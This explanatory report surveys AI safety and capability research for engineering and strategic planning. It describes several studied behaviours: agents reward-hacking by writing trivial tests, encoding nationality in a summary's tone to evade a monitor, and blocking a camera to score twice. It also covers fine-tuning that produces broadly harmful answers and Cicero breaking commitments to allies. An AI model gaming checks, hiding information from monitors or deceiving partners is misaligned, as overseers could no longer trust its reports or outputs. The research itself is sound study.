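After about 500 training steps, the agents responded very differently to a problem that asked for a program to sort a list. The ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Over ten training runs with each method, the ordinary agents scored higher in training but did worse on good tests that the researchers had held back.

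The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already too good at such problems to have much to learn. They acknowledge that this probably affected how it explored strategies.

In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. A second model penalised any reference to nationality. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time.

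The ordinary agents scored higher than is possible without using nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing. They had learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agents scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect their decisions.

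### What a short horizon costs

MONA can prevent an agent from learning excellent strategies as well as harmful ones. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of an AlphaGo move that baffled expert players but turned out to be brilliant, which an overseer would probably not have approved. In early 2025 they therefore advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose failures they considered limited and mostly detectable, and presented it as preparation for much stronger ones.

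The method can still produce an agent that is better than its overseer. If the approval correctly estimates how well an expert would do after each possible action, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert, because it always picks the action after which the expert would do best. The expert may not always manage this.

Good approval is harder to get outside a toy problem. The third test in the MONA paper used a small grid in which an agent pushes a box into a hole in view of a camera. An agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used the original experiment's published data to confirm a hacking rate of 91.5% with ordinary training and 0% with MONA. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with approval from a model trained on examples. The best agent never hacked, but it did the job properly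 only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% in the original experiment. Heath attributes this to too little training, which seems likely, since his runs lasted at most 3,072 steps and the original ones about a million.

The source of the approval also matters. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decisions that a fixed copy of the model later made, the agent again learned to hide nationality in its summaries. Drexler's rule for scoring advisers avoids using actual results for a similar reason, but under both methods the agent can still gain by making a bad step look good to the overseer.

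MONA also does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the agent could write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate. This is difficult in strategic planning, because a planner can write a 20-year flood defence plan in a single answer. That answer counts as one step, so a short training horizon does not limit how far ahead the plan looks.

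Another option is to limit how strongly the system optimises its score. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes "satisficers", which take the first action that is good enough, and "quantilizers", which choose at random from the best few per cent of actions. It adds that researchers have tested few of these methods on frontier systems, though MONA is a notable exception.

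### Hours of work and hours on the clock

The designer gave the bracket system six hours, so she needs to know how much work it can do in that time.

The best-known measure of the length of task that AI agents can handle is the time horizon, from the research organisation METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which the model would succeed half the time. METR calculates it in three steps:

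1. It pays professionals to do many of the tasks and records how long they take, and estimates the time for the rest.
2. It runs an agent on each task six times.
3. It fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds the point where the curve crosses 50%.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks the model can do, not how long the model runs. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. If the bracket system works four times as fast as an engineer, it could do 24 hours of her work in its six hours.

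A limit on clock time also does not limit the number of copies, so ten copies running side by side could do ten times as much work in the six hours. The time horizon doesn't include this extra work either, because METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

The latest reliable values reach about a day and a half of professional work. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary page that follows METR's data, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, and a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

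Even values below 16 hours need careful interpretation. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the agents had not achieved them legitimately. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ greatly, so a 12-hour horizon in software is weak evidence of how long a military plan the same model could make.

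### Counting tokens

A budget in tokens comes closer to limiting the work itself, since faster hardware doesn't increase it and parallel copies can share it. But the developer has to define it carefully. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), each agent gets 10 hours and 5 million tokens. Tokens the agent writes count twice as much as new ones it reads. It can call copies of its own model, but their tokens come out of the same budget, and it cannot call any other model. Without the last two rules, an agent could pass most of the work to a model whose tokens nobody counted.

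The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much a token budget restricts them. With the security company Irregular, it gave agents far larger budgets than usual on cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount:

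success rate ≈ c + b log₂(B)

B is the budget, c is a constant and b is the gain from each doubling. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 percentage points. Halving the 50-million-token budget would therefore lower the success rate only to about 25%. To halve the success rate to 15%, an operator would have to cut the budget to about 7 million tokens.

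A token cap can be more decisive for a single long task. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a computer network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. But the cap works only where somebody enforces it, because tokens are cheap. In the March tests, an attempt with the full 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average.

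Outside cybersecurity, the results vary. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the technical paper from AISI, compared typical budgets with larger ones on five other benchmarks, averaging over six models:

| Benchmark | Type of work | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
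| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large. The HealthBench result is more surprising, since multiplying the budget by more than 600 barely changed the score. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent.

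If AISI is right, a token budget should be a fairly effective limit on an AI system that designs brackets using a simulator. It might limit a strategic planning system much less, because that system gets little feedback before its plan goes into effect and so may do nearly as well with a small budget as with a large one.

Feedback also affects how much models gain from repeated attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts raised scores by 9.3 points when the models didn't know whether their answers were right, and by 25.2 points when someone told them. The limit of 1,000 simulator runs for the bracket therefore restricts how often the system can find out whether it is right, which a limit on tokens would not do.

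### Why the same budget permits more each year

A fixed token budget allows more work as models improve. AISI tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded the trend. At 4.7 months per doubling, a budget that allows one-hour tasks today would allow tasks of nearly six hours in a year.

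McFadyen and colleagues looked for the causes by comparing successive models on the same tasks. They included a set of cybersecurity tasks as well as the five benchmarks above:

- Newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks.
- On five of them, newer models succeeded more consistently at the tasks they could solve.
- On four, they used fewer tokens to solve a task.

Newer models also gain more from a larger budget. In the July results, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. But newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

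A developer who wants to keep a system to small jobs therefore has to measure each new model and reduce the budget to match. A budget can limit the length of a job, the number of attempts and the cost, but it offers little protection against harm that takes very few tokens, such as sending the confidential pump drawing to a stranger.

### When narrow training has broad effects

Experiments on what researchers call emergent misalignment show that fine-tuning a general model on a narrow task can change its behavior far outside that task. A company that fine-tunes a model on thousands of bracket designs, for example, might also change how it responds to requests that have nothing to do with brackets.

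*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on answers that contained code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025, and it was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

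For comparison, Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code and, separately, on insecure code presented as educational material. Neither dataset produced the broad change. The educational version shows that insecure code was not enough by itself to cause the change, and that the apparent reason for writing it mattered.

Researchers measure the effect by asking a model open questions, such as what it would wish for. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), GPT-4o rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and answers below 30 count as misaligned. A separate rating records whether the answer makes sense.

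In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. But the effect depends heavily on the model and the data. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), 86 of the 104 combinations of model and data tested had low or moderate rates.

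### Why the broad change may be easier to learn

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues argued the same year that broad misalignment is easier to produce than misalignment confined to the task a model was trained on. Betley and colleagues had suggested that models trained on insecure code picked up a "malicious persona" from it.

A model trained on bad code could learn to be harmful in general, or to be harmful only when the subject is code. Both fit the training data equally well, because all the examples are about code. The narrow habit is more complicated, since the model also has to learn when not to apply it, and nothing in the data teaches it that. This explanation of why narrow training can cause general harm is plausible but unproven. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* points out that most of the studies used different data and training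 methods, which makes their findings hard to combine.

Some of the findings may also depend on accidental features of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but much of this apparent cure came from differences in answer length. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. Narrow training still produced misalignment, but they concluded that the effect is more brittle than earlier work implied.

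A single misalignment rate can also hide which behaviours have changed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* measured eight kinds of behaviour separately and found that scores on Betley's original eight questions left 40.5% of the variation between models unexplained. Two fine-tuned models with the same score may therefore need different tests and repairs.

### Behaviour and capability

Emergent misalignment is a spread of behaviour rather than capability. The tests count how often a model gives harmful answers and don't measure whether it has gained new skills. A large language model could already write a toxic reply before it was trained on insecure code, and the training made it more likely to do so. The experiments therefore don't show that a narrow model would become general, and they don't test Yudkowsky's argument about red and blue cars, which concerns capability.

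The difference matters when a developer chooses between training a model from scratch and fine-tuning a language model. A model trained from scratch only on bracket shapes can produce bad brackets, but it can't give advice on money or medicine. A fine-tuned language model can, and bad training data could distort that advice. If its training data includes many brackets that are too weak, the developer should test its answers to unrelated questions, even if customers are supposed to ask only about brackets.

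This problem is hard to avoid in red-team testing, because a system that looks for security flaws has to learn from code that contains them. The educational comparison suggests that the system can learn from such code without the broad change if the training data makes the legitimate purpose clear.

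## Benchmark comparisons: specialised and general systems in engineering design

Few companies will want a model trained only on bracket shapes unless it designs brackets about as well as a general model. Developers usually compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Michaud and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, with some notable exceptions, the most competent systems in any domain were general ones and most specialised models were general models with extra training.

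### Where specialised models lead

AlphaFold is the best-known specialised success. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In CASP, a contest held every two years, entrants predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold 2, which Jumper, Evans and colleagues describe in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in the 2020 contest. According to assessments published in 2025, most of the strongest entries in the 2024 contest built on AlphaFold 2 or AlphaFold 3. RNA structures and the way antibodies bind to their targets remained difficult to predict.

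Weather forecasting followed a similar course. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes GraphCast, a model trained on 39 years of reconstructed weather. GraphCast beat the main physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute. In February 2025 the Centre began running its own learned model alongside the physics model.

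Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that the physics model still did better than GraphCast and similar models on record heat, cold and wind. AI models for engineering design could have the same weakness, because a new product may be unlike anything in their training data.

Protein folding and weather forecasting both have plentiful data from a single domain and an easy, trustworthy way to score predictions. Researchers can compare a predicted protein shape with the measured one, and anyone can check a forecast a few days later. In both fields, the question also takes the same form from one case to the next.

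However, both models competed with physics simulations and other specialised programs, not with general models. A language model that needs a protein structure can simply call AlphaFold. These cases show that a narrow model can do valuable work, but they provide little evidence about how one would fare against a general model competing for the same job.

### Fast substitutes for a simulator

The nearest equivalent in engineering is the surrogate, a model trained on a simulator's past results to predict new ones much faster. Cunha, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering*, include surrogates among the opportunities for AI in research and advanced engineering.

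Whether a surrogate is worth building depends largely on how often somebody will use it. The bracket system has a budget of 1,000 simulator runs. Suppose that a surrogate needs 5,000 runs as training data, after which each bracket needs only 20 real runs to check the finalists. For *J* brackets, and ignoring the small cost of training and running the surrogate, it saves computing when

5,000 + 20*J* < 1,000*J*

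which is true from the sixth bracket onwards. A company that makes hundreds of similar brackets should build one. A company that needs a single unusual bracket should use the simulator.

Published speed-ups should be read with some caution. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) examined 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard numerical method and found that 60 had compared against a weak version of it. Such comparisons can make a surrogate look far faster than it would against a simulator that engineers would choose for the job.

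### The dispute over chip placement

Researchers have argued for years about whether narrow models are better than older tools at chip placement, although the task looks well suited to a narrow model.

A chip contains large blocks, mostly memory, and a great many small cells. The blocks should be close together to keep the wires short, but not so close that there is no room for the wires. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, trained a Google system, later named AlphaChip, to place the blocks one at a time by reinforcement learning. Since completing a chip design takes far too long to do after every attempt, they scored each layout with a quick estimate:

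proxy cost = wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density

where λ and γ set the weight of each term. They reported that in under six hours the system produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts in power, performance and area.

Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, tried to reproduce this with the code Google had released and their own reconstruction of the missing parts. A commercial tool often did better than the reinforcement learning method, as did simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s that makes random changes and gradually becomes stricter about which to keep. They also found that the proxy cost was a poor guide to the quality of the finished chip. Whenever a proxy tracks the real objective poorly, a system can keep improving its score without improving the design.

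In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean objected that Cheng and colleagues had not first trained AlphaChip on other chips, had used a twentieth as many machines to collect experience and half as many graphics processors as the original study, and had stopped training too early. They added that the test chips used older manufacturing technology, and pointed to several generations of Google's own AI chips that include AlphaChip layouts. *Nature*, which had published the original paper, reviewed it again and in 2024 added an addendum instead of retracting it.

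The objection about practice is serious, because the method's main idea was to learn from earlier chips. But Google's internal use of AlphaChip doesn't establish that it beats the best alternative on the same chip, and outsiders can't run that comparison on Google's private designs. AlphaChip is evidently good enough for real products, but whether it is better than well-tuned conventional software is still disputed. The dispute has not involved any general model.

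### Hand-built strategy against general reasoning

Programming contests provide a more direct comparison. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), contestants have six problems worth 100 points each and may submit up to 50 programs per problem. Each problem has subtasks, so a slow or incomplete program can earn part of the score.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two of the company's systems on the 2024 problems. The specialised one, o1-ioi, began as the general reasoning model o1. OpenAI trained it further on programming and added a strategy that people had designed:

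1. Treat each subtask as a separate problem and generate 10,000 programs for it.
2. Have the model write test inputs, run the programs on them and group those that give the same outputs.
3. Rank the groups with a learned score and penalties for failed tests.
4. Submit programs from the best groups, starting with the hardest subtask.

In the live contest this earned 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Choosing 50 programs at random would have earned 156. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold threshold.

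OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, with no strategy designed for the contest. o3 generated 1,024 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computing to generate. It scored 395.64 under the normal limit. During training, o3 had learned on its own to check a fast program by writing a slow but simple one and comparing their outputs.

Ratings on CodeForces, a contest website, show how much each addition contributed:

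| System | Rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1 with more programming training | 1807 |
| The same, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| The same, with the full hand-built strategy (o1-ioi) | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

The hand-built selection added about 400 points, three times as many as the extra programming training. o3 scored 510 points higher still, which supports Ngo's premise that learned divisions of a job beat hand-designed ones. But o3 also had more training and fresher data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generality. o1-ioi was also a general model prepared for a narrow task rather than a narrow model.

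### Specialised programmers in 2026

Specialisation has since made a comeback. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, trained two of NVIDIA's general models on worked solutions to 22,000 contest problems, and gave the smaller one reinforcement learning as well. The share of points that each model earned with a single attempt at the 2025 IOI problems shows what this achieved:

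| Model | Size, in parameters | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano, general | 30 billion | 21.7% |
| Nano-CC, the same model after contest training | 30 billion | 48.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, general | 550 billion | 45.5% |
| Ultra-CC, the same model after contest training | 550 billion | 50.7% |
| GLM-5.2, general, from another developer | Not given | 66.0% |

After contest training, a small model outperformed a general model 18 times its size, which is a strong argument for specialisation where cost matters. However, a better general model outperformed both specialised models.

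In each of up to five rounds, the system generated about 200 programs, submitted ten varied ones and used their scores to guide the next round. These repeated attempts raised Nano-CC from 291 points to 468 and Ultra-CC from 304 to 502, both above the gold threshold of 438.3. On problems from the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where the only feedback is pass or fail, the gains were small and soon stopped. Partial scores evidently guide a generate-and-test loop much better than pass-or-fail results do.

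During IOI 2026, Ficek and colleagues ran a new version of Ultra-CC on the problems before their public release. It scored 535.4 out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant. The run followed the contest's rules on time, submissions and internet access, but it was unofficial and unsupervised, and it used up to 760 graphics processors. The team compressed the model to fit more attempts into the five-hour sessions, which made it 3.7 times as fast but reduced its single-attempt score from 59.4% to 52.8%. Extra attempts can more than make up for lower average quality when a reliable score is available to rank them.

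General models reached the same level that year. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals, an elite contest in Japan, an OpenAI system solved all five algorithm problems and scored 8,300 points against 4,300 for the human runner-up. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) describes the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small program around it to use more computing power. The system also won the open-ended optimisation division, which is closer to engineering design because there is no known best answer. The organisers had chosen a problem meant to favour people, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

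*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports an even higher score for Kimi K3, an open general model. It earned full marks on the IOI 2026 problems when it worked in a loop of solving, reviewing and revising. That score and Ultra-CC's come from different tests, so the safest conclusion is that contest programming no longer separates the best specialised systems from the best general ones.

### Olympiad mathematics

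The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 Google DeepMind entered two dedicated systems, AlphaGeometry 2 for geometry and AlphaProof for the other problems.

AlphaProof is close to a narrow model. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe a network of 3 billion parameters that suggests the next step in a proof and estimates how much remains. The network learned first from code and mathematical text, then from proofs written in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. A search explores the most promising branches. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates variants and trains on them before returning to the original.

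The two systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, at silver-medal level. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the computing took two to three days. A year later, an advanced version of Gemini, Google's general model, scored 35 points, working from the official wording and within the contest's limit of 4.5 hours per session. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the organisers graded its solutions. An experimental OpenAI model also scored 35, but former medallists, not the organisers, graded its proofs (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026).

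Luong and Lockhart acknowledge that the version of Gemini that won gold at the IMO had extra training on mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions to consult and some general hints about IMO problems. The ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 31.5%. But *Google DeepMind's Gemini wins Mathematical Olympiad gold using only natural language*, in The Decoder, reports that DeepMind researcher Vinay Ramasesh said a version without the IMO problems or instructions could earn the same 35 points. Gemini may therefore have needed little contest-specific help, though its training on mathematics probably mattered a great deal.

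By 2026, several systems had reached or approached full marks:

- Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced a perfect 42 under official grading, as The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports.
- An investor reported the same score for four other models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that AI agents based on Claude did the grading.
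- Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved the whole contest in a separate test, and a better program around GLM-5.2 raised its score from 20.7 to 32.0, according to the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026). Another AI model audited each proof, and three former medallists reviewed the audits.
- A specialised system from NVIDIA scored 30 under official grading, one point above the gold threshold.

The NVIDIA system is the most informative because *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes it in so much detail. The system combined a general model with two versions of that model trained on proofs. The models wrote, criticised and revised proofs for up to eight rounds, and a proof passed only if all 16 judgments by the two specialists rated it complete. At the end, the system's own checks put its total at about 32 points, two more than the official graders gave. A separate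 panel of AI models, which Moshkov and colleagues used after the contest, also scored the same two problems too high.

AlphaProof can't make that mistake, because Lean checks its proofs. This was the best reason to prefer the dedicated system, but general models can now use Lean too. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* reports solving all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set of university contest problems, with Lean checking every proof. On a harder set, its workflow solved 251 of 304 problems, compared with 112 in the official result for GPT-5.6. As in ARIA's plan, the reliability comes from a small checker, and the model that writes the proofs can be general.

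### AlphaEvolve: a general model in a scored loop

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, applies this division of labour to engineering. A general language model proposes programs, and an automatic evaluator selects which ones to keep. This is in effect Drexler's generate-and-test loop with a broad model as the generator. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection, where the language model supplies the mutations and the evaluator, usually written by the user, measures fitness.

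One of its first uses was to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine with plenty of free memory but no free processors can't take another job, so its memory goes to waste. The scheduler needs a formula that looks at what a job requires and what each machine has left, then picks the machine that will leave the least waste. One cycle of the search goes like this:

1. An engineer supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting formula written as a program, and an evaluator. Here the evaluator is a simulator that replays past jobs.
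2. AlphaEvolve takes some of the better programs found so far from its database and puts them into a prompt.
3. The language model proposes a change to the code, such as a larger penalty for using up a machine's last processors.
4. The system runs the new program in the simulator and scores it by how much capacity goes to waste.
5. If the program is correct and scores well, it goes into the database, where it may become the starting point for another change.

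*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) reports that the system's database also keeps programs that differ in features such as length, so that the search doesn't get stuck on small variations of one idea.

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve: A coding agent for scientific and algorithmic discovery*, report that the resulting scheduling formula recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. They preferred it to a scheduler trained by reinforcement learning, partly because the formula was a short program that engineers could read and debug. In this case, a general model's output was easier to inspect than a specialised network would have been.

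The loop doesn't depend on one company's model either. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same type, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

AlphaEvolve is a bounded system with a general-purpose model inside. The model has no direct access to the data centres, and the engineers receive only a program and its score. The model's abilities are still just as broad, so the computer that runs its proposed code has to be isolated.

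The quality of the loop's results also depends on its evaluator. If a program for scoring brackets measures the stress at 200 fixed points, the search may find a shape with a dangerously thin neck between two of them. Writing a good evaluator can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the unstated constraints that AlphaEvolve needed to produce valid solutions, because many details emerged only once the experiments were running.

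### What tests of engineering design leave out

Contest problems state all their requirements, stand alone and cause no harm if answered wrongly, which is rarely true of engineering jobs. Tests designed to be closer to those jobs have exposed weaknesses in general models.

*DesignQA* (Doris, Grandi and colleagues, 2024) tested general models on the rulebook of a student racing competition, together with drawings and images of parts. The models often failed to find the relevant rule or to recognise a component in an image. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) set design tasks in nine engineering fields and used simulations to check whether the designs worked. The strongest models at the time failed many of the tasks. All these models are now out of date, so the results are better evidence of which tasks are difficult than of how a current model would score.

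Specialised training has helped with some engineering design tasks. For *CAD-Coder* (2025), Doris, Alam and colleagues trained an open model to turn a picture of a part into code for computer-aided design (CAD) software. In their tests, all of its code ran, and the shapes matched the originals better than those from GPT-4.5, then one of OpenAI's leading models. For the chip-design study *ChipNeMo* (2023), Liu, Ene and colleagues trained a language model further on NVIDIA's internal documents and code. It beat GPT-4 at answering engineers' questions and writing scripts for design tools, probably in part because GPT-4 had not been trained on those documents.

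These specialised systems do well on tasks that already have a clear target. CAD-Coder's score measures whether the shape matches the picture, not whether the part can carry a load, whether a machine can make it or whether anyone needs it. Three other parts of design work are almost impossible to include in a benchmark.

Requirements are often unclear at the start. If the designer of the pump bracket forgets to mention salt air, a benchmark would have to reward the system for asking about it. The AlphaEvolve experts had the same problem, although in their field they could at least score the answers.

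A part also has to fit with everything around it. A bracket that is ideal on its own may block a pipe, need a supplier the company doesn't use, or make the pump harder to service. Cunha and colleagues expect AI agents to coordinate simulations, databases and optimisation programs, but think the results will still depend on objectives, physical models and checks that people supply.

Finally, someone must be accountable for the design. If the bracket breaks and the pump falls on a worker, it matters who approved the drawing and on what evidence. Cunha and colleagues treat safety, compliance, traceability and accountability as non-negotiable in mechanical engineering, and argue that accurate predictions alone do not justify using a system. Their paper grew out of a discussion among engineers rather than an experiment, but few engineers would dispute the point. A narrow model may have an advantage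 here because its valid range is much easier to state than a general model's. If a surrogate was trained on aluminium brackets with loads of up to 1,000 newtons, software can reject any request outside that range.

### Dividing the bracket job

Taken together, the comparisons suggest a division like this:

| Part of the job | Best candidate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a request into requirements | A general model working with the designer | It takes knowledge of people and of how they use things, and no automatic score exists |
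| Proposing shapes for a familiar type of part | A narrow model | Past designs supply the data, and a simulator supplies the score |
| Proposing an unfamiliar type of part | A general model in a scored loop | There are few past examples to learn from |
| Estimating stresses | A surrogate, with the simulator checking finalists | It is fast, and errors are easy to catch |
| Fitting the part into the larger machine | A general model with specialised tools | The constraints come from many fields |
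| Approving the design | A person | Somebody has to be responsible |

A narrow model can therefore take over much of the repetitive middle stages of a design job if the company has enough similar jobs and a score that tracks real performance. The chip dispute shows how much trouble a doubtful score can cause, even with plenty of data and computing power. A general model remains useful at the beginning, when the requirements are vague, and whenever the job changes.

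Like pruned models, specialised systems often need a general model at the start. A version of Gemini translated about a million ordinary maths problems into the 80 million formal ones that AlphaProof trained on. General models from DeepSeek and the developer of GLM-5.2 wrote the solutions used to train NVIDIA's specialised programming models. AlphaFold learned from laboratory measurements and GraphCast from weather records, but a company without a comparable archive of bracket designs might have to use a general model to create one.

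## Simulations and field trials: AI in strategic planning

A simulator can score 1,000 brackets in an afternoon, but nothing comparable can score a flood defence plan. The city will build only one of its plans, and the flood that tests it may not come for 20 years. Researchers therefore study AI planners through substitutes, each of which leaves out part of real strategy:

| Substitute | What it can measure | What it leaves out |
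|---|---|---|
| Board games | Who wins under fixed rules, over many games | Real rules and aims, which are often unclear and can change |
| War games | How a planner behaves in a crisis that nobody wants to stage | Whether real events would follow the rules of the game |
| Staff exercises | How fast people and software produce options, and what experts think of them | What would have happened if anyone had carried the options out |
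| Forecasting | Accuracy about events that really happen | The choice of what to do about them |

### Cicero, a planner for one game

Diplomacy is a board game set in Europe just before the First World War. Seven players compete for supply centres, the regions that determine who wins. They start roughly equal, so anyone who wants to gain an advantage needs allies. Each turn they negotiate and then submit orders, and nothing forces them to keep their promises.

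In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, an AI system that plays the full game and negotiates in ordinary English. According to *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), it combined a language model of 2.7 billion parameters with planning algorithms, and it needed extensive training on games between people. In each turn, the two parts worked together roughly like this:

1. The planning part chose a set of moves. Playing France, for example, it might decide to send a fleet to Portugal and an army to Marseilles.
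2. The language model received these moves and wrote messages that fitted them.
3. The other players replied, and Cicero sometimes changed its moves as a result.
4. When the time for talking ran out, Cicero submitted its final orders.

In an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports a later, independent test in which Cicero won 20 of 24 games. Each game had two to four people, who were told that a machine was playing, and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats.

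That is a little less impressive than it sounds, because Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win. But with each of the seven countries, it ended with more supply centres on average than people did.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also had copies of Cicero play 180 games against one another, with some copies able to talk and the rest silent. The most useful kind of communication added about 0.2 supply centres to a player's result, with a margin of error that included zero. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. So Cicero probably won mostly through planning rather than conversation.

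A planner of this kind can also find strategies that people overlook. Diplodocus, a Meta system, plays a version of the game without messages. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, describes how Diplodocus repeatedly found strategies that experienced players usually avoid, such as playing Germany, traditionally a land power, mainly with ships.

This kind of skill is much harder to get outside a game. Meta gave Wongkamjan and colleagues access to more than 40,000 recorded games of Diplomacy, but no city has records of that many flood defence programmes.

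### Honest messages and broken promises

*AI Finds A Way* explains that Cicero's developers tied its messages to its plans, so it generally would not lie about what it was doing. But it still misled its allies.

Suppose that Cicero is playing Germany and tells England that it will move to Sweden. A few minutes later it finds a better move, an attack on the English in Norway, and it doesn't tell England. England loses Norway, even though the message matched Cicero's plan when Cicero sent it.

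Wongkamjan and colleagues call this a broken commitment. If *a* is the action that a player promised and *A* is the set of final orders, the player has broken a commitment when

*a* ∉ *A*

They count it as deception even if the player only had a change of mind, because the ally goes on relying on the promise. A program compared the messages with the orders and flagged these shares:

| Sender | Recipient | Messages with a broken commitment |
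|---|---|---|
| Cicero | A person | 0.76% |
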